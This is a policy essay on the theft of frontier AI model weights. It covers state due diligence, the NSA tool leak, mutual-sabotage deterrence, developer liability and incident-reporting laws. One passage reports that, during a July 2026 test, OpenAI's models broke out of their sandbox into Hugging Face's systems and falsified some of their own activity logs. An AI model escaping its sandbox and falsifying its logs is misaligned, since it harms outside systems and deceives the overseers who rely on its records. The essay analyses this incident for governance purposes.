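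Due diligence appeals to victims of cyberattacks because they can invoke it without naming the attacker. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, a *Texas Law Review* article, describes careless states as "proxies for unidentified or unreachable malicious actors". The negligence doctrine for nuclear terrorism rests on the same idea.

The most influential application of due diligence to cyberspace is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 of 2017, in which a group of legal experts set out 154 rules (Patrick, *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle*). The experts agreed unanimously that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, but they thought it required states only to take feasible measures against attacks they know about, not to prevent attacks in general.

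### Which states accept it

The manual records the experts' opinion, and governments are divided. *Due diligence*, a page maintained by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects the governments' statements.

| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | Governments |
|---|---|
| A binding obligation | France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the African Union and others |
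| A voluntary norm, or not yet settled law | The United Kingdom, Israel, New Zealand, Canada |
| No general obligation identified, but a state that receives notice of harmful activity must take reasonable steps | The United States |
| No state shall knowingly allow activities that "undermine national security or interests", with no explicit statement on legal status | China |

The American position matters most for stolen frontier models, because many of the leading developers are in the United States. The legal scholars Jensen and Watts argue that the United States should return to its earlier view, because it has benefited from invoking due diligence in past litigation and diplomacy. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, think the argument over a single cyber rule is too all-or-nothing, because a patchwork of existing duties already requires states to take reasonable steps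 against online harm.

States have agreed on a weaker, voluntary norm. UNIDIR recounts that a UN expert group adopted it in 2015, and that under it no state should knowingly let anyone commit wrongful cyber acts from its territory. The group's 2021 successor explained that a state counts as knowing about such an act when it is aware of it or has received notice in good faith, and added that states need not monitor all activity on their networks.

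The International Law Commission is now studying due diligence as a separate topic. In her first report (2026), its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledges that the concept's legal character is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to all fields, possibly including cyberspace. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, called due diligence "one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law". In a statement to the UN's new forum on cybersecurity, the EU repeated that due diligence applies to cyberspace and counted more than 100 states that have published positions on international law in that area. These efforts concern cyber operations in general, and none of them sets out a host state's duty to secure AI models.

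### What it would ask of a host state

Due diligence would require the least of a host state before the theft. Brazil would argue that the United States should have forced the developer to guard its weights. But the group could have attacked Brazil without using any American computers, and a careless developer is not attacking anyone. Ireland accepts some duty of prevention but limits it to cases where a state knows that people within its jurisdiction intend harmful cyber activities.

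Brazil might have a stronger claim under the law on hazardous activities. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes that had damaged property across the border in Washington State. In separate articles of 2001, the International Law Commission wrote that a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm or reduce the risk of it. Costa Rica and Norway hold that similar duties extend to cyberspace. If training a dangerous model counted as a hazardous activity, a host state that required no security might be in breach. But weights, unlike the smelter's fumes, cause harm only after a thief takes them and someone decides to misuse them.

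*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from the right to life. It argues that human rights law obliges states to regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, security and supervision, and that this duty covers AI. The court decisions it relies on refer to protecting "citizens whose lives might be endangered", so foreign victims would have to show that the host state owed the duty to them too.

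Even if such a duty exists, it may be easy to meet. Austria measures diligence by what one could expect of an average "good government", and accepts that the standard changes with technology. If no government requires its developers to reach SL4, RAND's security level for stopping most state hackers, a host state could say that it had been as careful as any other state.

The case for a duty to warn is stronger once the host state knows of the theft. Austria thinks a state that knows of a harmful cyber operation from its territory must at least inform the injured state, though Italy sees no general obligation to share information. Unlike the mines in Albania's waters, a stolen model may no longer be on the host's territory. The better basis for a duty to warn may therefore be the court's "elementary considerations of humanity", which do not depend on where the danger is. No court has considered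 whether that argument applies to stolen software.

If a state is responsible only for what it knows, its government also has a reason not to find out. Norway and Austria weaken that incentive by holding a state responsible for what it should have known, while New Zealand would require actual knowledge. But Norway adds that a state is less likely to be at fault for missing a sophisticated, previously unknown attack, and a capable intelligence service would probably use that kind of attack to steal weights.

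Due diligence applies most clearly to the state where the stolen copy is running. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down servers used to attack it, whoever was behind the attack. If the thief had rented chips in an American data centre, Washington would have to take reasonable steps once Brazil notified it, even under the US position. This duty would often fall on a country that had nothing to do with developing or losing the model.

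The penalties are also modest. France holds that a failure of diligence can justify diplomatic measures and countermeasures but not the use of force, and Switzerland says the responsible state may also owe reparations. By contrast, strategists writing about stolen nuclear material were considering military retaliation.

### The leaked NSA hacking tools

The closest precedent for a dangerous digital file escaping a country's control began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing some hacking tools and trying to sell others. Security researchers attributed the tools to the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 14 April 2017 the group released a batch that included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over a computer remotely without any action by its user. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly because the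 NSA had warned the company after learning of the loss, but many organisations had not installed the fix.

On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and auditors estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. A security researcher limited the damage by finding a web address that acted as an off switch.

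NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the tools leaked. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread using EternalBlue, a second leaked tool and passwords it collected. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no working way to recover their files. It severely disrupted the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

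In December 2017, the United States, Britain and several allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and the following February they blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Both countries denied responsibility. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 and six Russian intelligence officers in 2020, but all of them remained beyond the reach of American courts. Two hostile states had used the same American tool within seven weeks of each other, so recognising the tool did not help identify either attacker.

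Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the NSA. He compared the theft of the tool from the agency to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and asked governments to report software flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promptly cited Microsoft's account to argue that American intelligence was the source of the trouble. Chinese state media also said the United States was partly to blame.

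But no government is publicly known to have demanded compensation from the United States or brought a legal claim. Investigators have never publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools, and the NSA has not officially acknowledged that the tools were its own.

The outcome is unsurprising under the law of attribution, because the NSA did not direct or adopt either attack. It is more surprising politically, because a government agency had built EternalBlue as a weapon and kept the flaw secret from Microsoft. That gave the victims a stronger grievance than they would have against the host of a robbed private company. But they also had reasons to stay quiet, since many were American allies, a fix had been available, and other governments keep hacking tools of their own. A theft that led to mass deaths might produce a different reaction, but on this record a host state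 has little reason to expect to be held responsible. A stolen model also looks harder to contain than EternalBlue, because Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue used, while nobody can issue an update that disables a stolen copy.

### Threatening each other's AI projects

States that expect little from courts may rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one such arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Their methods range from covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

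Hendrycks and colleagues include stolen weights on their ladder of escalating hostile acts. They consider it implausible that a company could protect its models from a superpower, so they aim their security measures at terrorists and insiders, which is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL5. These measures would shut out rogue groups while leaving each superpower able to watch and damage the other's work.

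In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also warn that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. On this view, the draft SL5 standard could make war more likely if it succeeded.

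Critics doubt that the threats would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a rival could not tell when a project had crossed the line, because AI abilities grow gradually, developers cannot predict them well, and a model can improve considerably after its main training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state could treat fully automated AI research as the line, that such research would probably need months to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can also deter.

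MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but argue that defending itself would use up resources and reveal its intentions.

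Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. For example, the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. They also list the difficulty of attributing AI-run attacks as a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage wrecks a project no matter who did it. This is correct in terms of the earlier condition, where sabotage lowers the attempt's chance of success (s) and attribution affects only the chance of punishment (q). But a government that cannot tell who sabotaged its data centre may still strike back, and it may pick the wrong country.

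### What theft does to the balance

Theft can make sabotage less necessary, because a rival that can copy the leading model every few months has less to fear from it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to, which would keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter on their essay pointed out that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

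The gap may reopen quickly, though. The thief gets only the version that was stolen, and if models do most of the research, progress depends heavily on how many copies each side can run. A rival with the same model and a quarter of the chips could run only about a quarter as many copies.

Theft also makes sabotage less effective. Suppose that an attack on any one site has a 70 per cent chance of disabling the model there, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of disabling the original and one stolen copy is

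0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent

and with two stolen copies it falls to about 34 per cent. In practice the copies would be harder to hit than the original. MAIM relies on training needing huge data centres that are difficult to hide, whereas a thief can run a finished model on far fewer chips. If a third country or a criminal group had the copy, the two superpowers could wreck each other's data centres without touching it.

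A break-in can also look like the start of an attack. An intruder who can read the weights may be able to alter them, and the developer may not know whether the intruder meant to steal the weights or tamper with them. Its government could respond to a theft as if it were sabotage.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, proposes that the United States commit to specific responses to weight theft, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It calls the lack of a clear posture a significant gap in US strategy, and recommends a detailed, largely classified policy alongside a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement. This is hard to reconcile with MAIM. A government that followed both would leave its developers' weights within reach of Chinese intelligence and then punish China for taking them. It could try to tolerate spying on a project's progress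 and punish only the copying of weights, but an intruder with enough access to monitor progress would often be close to having enough to copy the weights.

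## Can a developer be made to pay for harm done with its stolen model?

Even if Brazil had no claim against the United States, people hurt in Brazilian hospitals could sue the developer. They would argue that it guarded its weights carelessly and that this led to their injuries. They would not need to find the thief or show that any government had broken international law.

In the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, lawyers call this a negligence claim. Judges developed most of the rules case by case, and the details vary from state to state. The person suing has to prove four things:

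- duty: the developer owed that person reasonable care;
- breach: the developer took less care than it should have;
- causation: the lapse led to the injury;
- damage: the person suffered an actual loss.

No court has yet decided such a case over stolen weights. The closest precedent is a lawsuit over anthrax.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died, the first of whom was Robert Stevens, a photo editor who worked in Boca Raton, Florida.

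The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which many laboratories kept for research. Scientists grew spores from the letters and found the mutations that made a few colonies look unusual. The FBI then collected more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad and tested them for four of these mutations. The eight samples that had all four descended from one flask at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

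A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the department had overstated the strength of the scientific evidence. The results supported a link to the flask but did not prove one, partly because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture. The FBI had also relied on laboratories to supply their own samples, so the quality of its reference library depended on their cooperation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* lists the letters among cases whose origins investigators have struggled to determine, and argues that genetic evidence alone is unlikely to identify a culprit.

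Stevens's widow, Maureen, did not need to identify the culprit to sue the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, for failing to keep anthrax secure. She alleged that samples had gone missing from the army laboratory as early as 1992, and that Battelle had not checked the backgrounds of staff who handled anthrax. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Florida Supreme Court whether state law imposed such a duty.

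In October 2008 the Florida court answered yes, by four votes to one. Justice Anstead (2008) reasoned in *United States v. Stevens* that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must carry it out with reasonable care, and that the duty grows with the risk. A criminal's involvement does not remove the duty if the defendant's own conduct gave the criminal the opportunity. The court cited a case in which criminals attacked a British tourist in a car whose licence plate marked it as a rental. The rental company should have realised that criminals were targeting such cars.

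The government also argued that it had only failed to act, which the law is less ready to treat as grounds for liability than harmful action. The court rejected this argument because the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax and had made Stevens worse off by failing to secure it. The public could also do almost nothing to protect itself once the spores were out.

The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue. In November 2011 the government settled for $2.5 million without admitting fault, so no court decided whether the army had been careless or whether this had caused the death. That July, the government's lawyers had undercut the FBI's criminal case by stating in a court filing that Ivins's secure laboratory lacked the specialised equipment needed to make such a dry powder. The department soon amended the filing.

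A developer would have a similar motive to dispute that its model was involved, and it would hold the secret questions needed to test a suspected copy. A court could order the developer to hand them over, but only if the victims had enough evidence to start a case.

### From a duty to a payment

Florida's answer does not bind other states. A California court would weigh how foreseeable the harm was against the burden of preventing it and the availability of insurance, among other things. Developers would have trouble denying that theft is foreseeable, since they publish reports warning about it. But they could argue that weights differ from anthrax because most uses of a model are harmless, and hospitals can partly protect themselves from hackers.

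To decide whether a developer was careless, a court might use a test from Judge Learned Hand, who held in 1947 that a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose that a limit on outgoing data costs $5 million a year, and cuts the yearly chance of a theft that leads to $1 billion of harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The limit prevents

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

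of expected harm a year, so a developer that did without it would be careless. An SL5 facility costing $2 billion a year would pass the test only if a theft threatened about $100 billion of harm, even if the facility removed the 2 per cent risk entirely. RAND's levels would help a court compare a developer with its competitors, but matching them is not always enough. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losses in a storm because the boats had no working radios, although few tugboats carried them at the time.

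Causation is probably the hardest part. The victims must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the attacker used this developer's model. Evidence that gives an 85 per cent chance would be enough, but if there are many candidate models, the chance for any one of them might be only 5 per cent, which would not. Even if the victims prove this, the developer can argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with a free open-weight model. This argument is strong if such models trail the frontier by only a few months, and weak if the attack needed a capability that only the stolen model had.

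The developer would also argue that the thief's crime broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Courts accepted similar arguments after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, when they dismissed claims against companies that had made fertiliser of the kind used in the bombs. But those companies had sold a legal product to the public. Under the usual American rule, a crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Guarding weights badly is careless because somebody may steal and misuse them, so the theft alone should not excuse the developer. A court would be less likely to blame the developer for the latest owner's actions with each further sale of the stolen copy and each year that passes.

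Damage is easy to prove when somebody dies or loses property. American courts are much less willing to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the income a shop loses while its bank is offline, so many victims of a cyberattack might receive nothing.

### Paying without fault

Justice Wells, who dissented in the anthrax case, thought the court should have applied strict liability, which makes anyone who carries on an extremely dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Wells would still have answered no, because in Florida such a person is liable only to people they should recognise as likely victims, not to the general public.

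A company can be held strictly liable even when thieves cause the harm. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage, Alaska, and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's supreme court held in 1978 that the companies responsible for the store had to pay, even though the explosion was a deliberate crime.

Nuclear law goes furthest in holding operators liable for harm caused by stolen material. Under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, a 1963 treaty, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable, and no proof of fault is needed. The operator stays liable for material stolen from the plant, although claims expire no later than 20 years after the theft. It is not liable if armed conflict or civil war directly caused the damage. In return, a country can cap what its operators pay. Operators must carry insurance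 up to the cap, and the state covers any shortfall in that insurance.

The United States did not join this treaty. Its Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar system because companies would not build reactors while facing unlimited claims. Other companies can still be liable under the act, but the operator's insurance covers them too. An operator carries $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If that runs out, all the operators contribute more than $150 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. If regulators declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators can no longer argue that they were not at fault. Regulators have never declared one, even after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

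The American act covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage at a plant or during transport, but not acts of war. It is less clear whether the act would cover a bomb that terrorists built elsewhere from stolen material, so the treaty is the better model for stolen weights.

If the treaty were copied for AI, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or argue over whether the thief's actions broke the chain of causation. They would still have to prove which developer's model the attacker had used, just as victims under the treaty must show which plant the material came from. Radiation injuries are distinctive enough for a special law to cover them, but a fraud committed with a stolen model looks much like any other fraud. An AI law would need a threshold of harm, such as a number of deaths, and a register of the models it covered.

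The industry would also have to fund a pool. The United States has over 90 reactors to share the cost of a nuclear accident, but far fewer frontier developers. If six developers had to match the $16 billion available for a nuclear accident, each would have to promise more than $2.5 billion. They might accept this in exchange for a cap on their liability, as the nuclear industry did. But a cap would give developers less reason to spend on security, unless insurers charged careless ones more.

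### What the law requires in December 2026

California was the first American state to pass a law on frontier AI safety. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of protection. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law doesn't specify which attackers a developer's security should stop. A developer could therefore comply by promising to keep out only amateurs and then doing so. The bill lost its liability provisions after industry lobbying, according to Winshell's San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). But SB 53 leaves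 existing rights to sue in place, and victims could cite a developer's broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", or if it leads to a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer that discovers a theft therefore has no duty to report it until the harm has happened, when a warning may be useless. An intelligence service could use a stolen model for years without the developer having to report the theft, and so could a criminal group that caused $900 million of damage and injured nobody.

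New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was once broader than California's law. An earlier text from the New York State Senate counted the theft of weights as an incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if no one was injured. The Senate then passed an amendment with California's narrower wording, and the governor signed it in March 2026. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In exchange, New York kept some stronger features, including a new office that can write detailed rules, which California's agency generally cannot, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That office could in principle specify what weight security requires.

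The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue for violations. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, points out that developers can also still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Any developer whose model was stolen would make that argument.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Theft of weights counts as such a breach even if no one has been hurt. Several leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

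| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Weight security | Developer publishes its own practices | Developer publishes its own practices | Adequate protection |
| When a theft is reportable | After death, injury or catastrophe | After death, injury or catastrophe | When it is a serious breach |
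| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 5 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws also cover few models. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and CSIS cites estimates that only three models had passed that mark by May 2026. The European threshold is ten times lower, and regulators can add smaller models that they consider dangerous. Developers are using computing power more efficiently, so a stolen model could be one of the best in the world and still fall outside California's definition of a "frontier model".

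The EU's new rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable without proof of fault. They would probably not help victims of a stolen model, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, it would adopt much of the states' approach and block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, the reporting rules in California and New York could lapse, and whether a developer had to report the theft of its model would depend on how the federal law defined an incident.

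### Whether California had to be told

The July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, was an early example of how SB 53 works in practice. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured.

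KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies to only one kind of incident. Besides reporting injuries and catastrophes, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents also falsified some of their own activity logs. A prosecutor could argue that the test was not meant to elicit this deception, but would still have to show the greater risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgment.

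California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the incident. Enforcement was already hard to follow. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released an earlier model. OpenAI denied this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm whether it was investigating.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. It would have counted the theft of weights as an incident if the theft showed a greater risk of serious harm. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30 per cent for repeat violations.

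OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and incidents in which a model could break through another company's security. That would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state and independent testing. If legislators take this up, they could also delete a few words from SB 53 so that developers must report stolen weights even when no one has been injured.

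### Would developers hide thefts?

The main objection to making developers pay is that it gives them a reason to conceal thefts, since a public announcement would tell future victims whom to sue. Levi feared that states would likewise conceal thefts of nuclear material.

Companies do hide thefts. In 2016 hackers took the personal data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers. State laws required Uber to notify the people affected, but it paid the hackers $100,000 to keep quiet and disguised the payment as a reward for finding a software flaw. The public learned of the theft a year later, after a new chief executive took over. Uber paid American states $148 million, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

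Legislators can respond by making reporting compulsory, so that concealment is itself an offence. The Uber case shows that this does not always prevent a cover-up, but also that a cover-up can leave the people involved worse off than the theft would have. The deadline for reporting stolen weights would need to start as soon as a developer has good reason to suspect a theft, as New York's 72-hour limit does for the incidents it covers. California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, which gives developers a reason not to look too hard for one.

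Reports also need some protection. The reports California receives are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions legislators and the governor see may omit trade secrets. This makes reporting safer for developers, but an injured family might never learn of a theft. A 2022 federal law on attacks against critical infrastructure handles this better. Prosecutors and victims cannot use a company's report as evidence against it, but they can still use the underlying facts if they find them another way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

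Another reply is a safe harbour, under which a developer that met an agreed standard could not be sued for a theft. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies that follow a recognised security programme a similar defence against data-breach claims. A developer with this protection has much less to fear from reporting a theft, and more reason to report it if staying silent would end the protection. California may now have a way to certify developers, because SB 813, signed in 2026, sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems. A California Assembly analysis describes them as able to judge whether a developer goes beyond the legal minimum.

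A safe harbour would leave some victims without compensation. If the standard were SL3, a state could steal the weights of a fully compliant developer, and the people harmed would have nobody to sue. A fund paid for by the developers would compensate them. A weak standard would be worse than none, because it would protect developers that a court might have found careless.

Insurance helps in a more practical way. Insurers usually require prompt notice of a loss, so a developer that hid a theft would risk losing its cover. They could also inspect security and charge more where it is poor. But they have no past thefts of frontier weights to estimate the risk from, and many cyber policies exclude major attacks by states, which are the thieves most likely to succeed. Merck spent years in court after the NotPetya attack because its insurers argued that the attack, a Russian operation, counted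 as war. Merck won its appeal in 2023, and insurers have since tightened the wording of these exclusions.

Finally, employees can report what their company hides. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who do so, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that a late change narrowed the protection. It now covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer would probably qualify, but a contractor who noticed the stolen file would not. The employee must also believe that the company has broken SB 53 or created a specific danger of catastrophe. Concealing a theft in which nobody is hurt does not break SB 53. Other California law protects employees who report other violations. New York dropped whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act.

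### Whether the fines matter

The smallest company that California can fine has $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under European rules, the same developer could owe a fine of $600 million.

A fine affects concealment only if it changes the developer's calculation. Suppose that announcing a theft would cost a developer $50 million in lost customers and investors. If it hides the theft, there is a chance d that the truth comes out, in which case it loses the $50 million anyway and pays a fine F. Hiding costs less than reporting when

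d × ($50 million + F) < $50 million

With a $1 million fine, the developer is better off hiding the theft unless the chance of exposure is above 98 per cent. With a $600 million fine, it is better off reporting once that chance passes about 8 per cent. A scandal over a cover-up might cost more than the theft itself, which would make hiding less attractive in both cases. But a $1 million fine would matter little to a company of that size under any plausible adjustment to these figures.

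SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but its fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A young company with one excellent model and few customers could therefore ignore the requirement without being fined.

Damages could be far larger than fines, because a negligence claim has no fixed limit and one attack may have thousands of victims. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If a stolen model caused $100 billion of harm, a company worth $10 billion would go bankrupt and its victims would receive at most a tenth of their losses. The developer would also have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the first $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would give victims more, and the premiums would make a developer pay for some of the risk before any theft occurred.

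## In which cases would the threat of punishment change the attacker's choice?

Thieves want model weights for different reasons, so a penalty that deters one may not deter another. A state may want to use a model in secret or to speed up its own AI research. A criminal may want to sell it, and an activist may want to publish it. Any of them may want to use it, free of the developer's safeguards, to attack somebody.

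### What the thief stands to gain

States would gain most from stealing unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, predicts that China would use a stolen internal model for military purposes and AI research. Chinese developers could also use it to train smaller, cheaper models, getting around American limits on the chips they can buy. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes research five times faster, which would help a lagging country overtake the leader. If the developer had trained the model on internal documents, a thief might also extract trade secrets by questioning it, although a reader of Banerjee's essay doubted that current models are trained on such documents.

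Stealing a model already on sale is worth less to a state that can catch up in other ways. The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind American AI. In July 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, put the gap at three to five months, according to Defense One (2026). Distillation narrows the gap without access to the weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can distil them from the copy. The gain from theft (B in the deterrence condition) is therefore the difference in value between the stolen model and the best alternative available to the state.

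The same is true of attackers who want to avoid safeguards. *Cyber Weapon Index*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, finds that every US frontier provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks. But GLM-5.3-Flash can carry out attacks while running on a user's own computer, where no provider monitors it. An attacker who can manage with a model like that has little reason to steal a frontier model's weights.

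The market for stolen weights is probably small, since Banerjee expects only countries racing to build the most advanced AI to buy them. Activists who publish weights don't need a buyer. A state has less reason to publish them, because revealing that it had stolen from an American company would hurt its diplomatic relations.

### The condition with numbers

An attacker holds back when s × B is less than K + q × C. Suppose that a successful theft is worth 100 to the attacker (B), that the penalty would cost it 500 (C) and that an attempt costs 5 (K). The attempt has an even chance of success (s = 0.5). The chance of a penalty (q) is 0.075, as before (0.5 for noticing, 0.5 for naming the right thief and 0.3 for following through). These figures are illustrative. They give

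expected gain = 0.5 × 100 = 50

expected cost = 5 + 0.075 × 500 = 42.5

so theft pays. If better investigation raised the chance of naming the thief from 0.5 to 0.8, q would rise to 0.12 and the expected cost to 65. If better security instead cut the chance of success to 0.2, the expected gain would fall to 20. Either change would deter the theft.

If only one number changes, theft stops paying at these points:

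| What changes | Starting value | Theft stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (s) | 0.5 | below 0.425 |
| Chance of noticing | 0.5 | above 0.6 |
| Chance of naming the thief | 0.5 | above 0.6 |
| Chance that a penalty follows | 0.3 | above 0.36 |
| Penalty (C) | 500 | above 600 |
| Cost of trying (K) | 5 | above 12.5 |

Small changes are enough here only because the example starts close to the break-even point. If the model were worth 300 to the attacker, neither better investigation nor better security would deter the theft alone. With better investigation, the expected gain would be 150 and the cost 65. With better security, the gain would be 60 and the cost 42.5. With both, the gain would be 60 and the cost 65, which is just enough to deter the theft.

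A government might well put the value that high if it believes the first country to build far more capable AI will stay ahead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players advised a simulated US government during an AI crisis. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Foreign officials who share that belief would be harder to deter.

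### A state steals a model and uses it only in secret

The first reason deterrence fails in this case is that the theft is unlikely to be noticed. Nobody outside the thief's government sees the copy in use, so the only evidence is whatever the break-in left behind. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), expert panels convened in January 2026 worried that many AI companies still have the security habits of a university or a start-up, which leaves them open to "undetected compromise".

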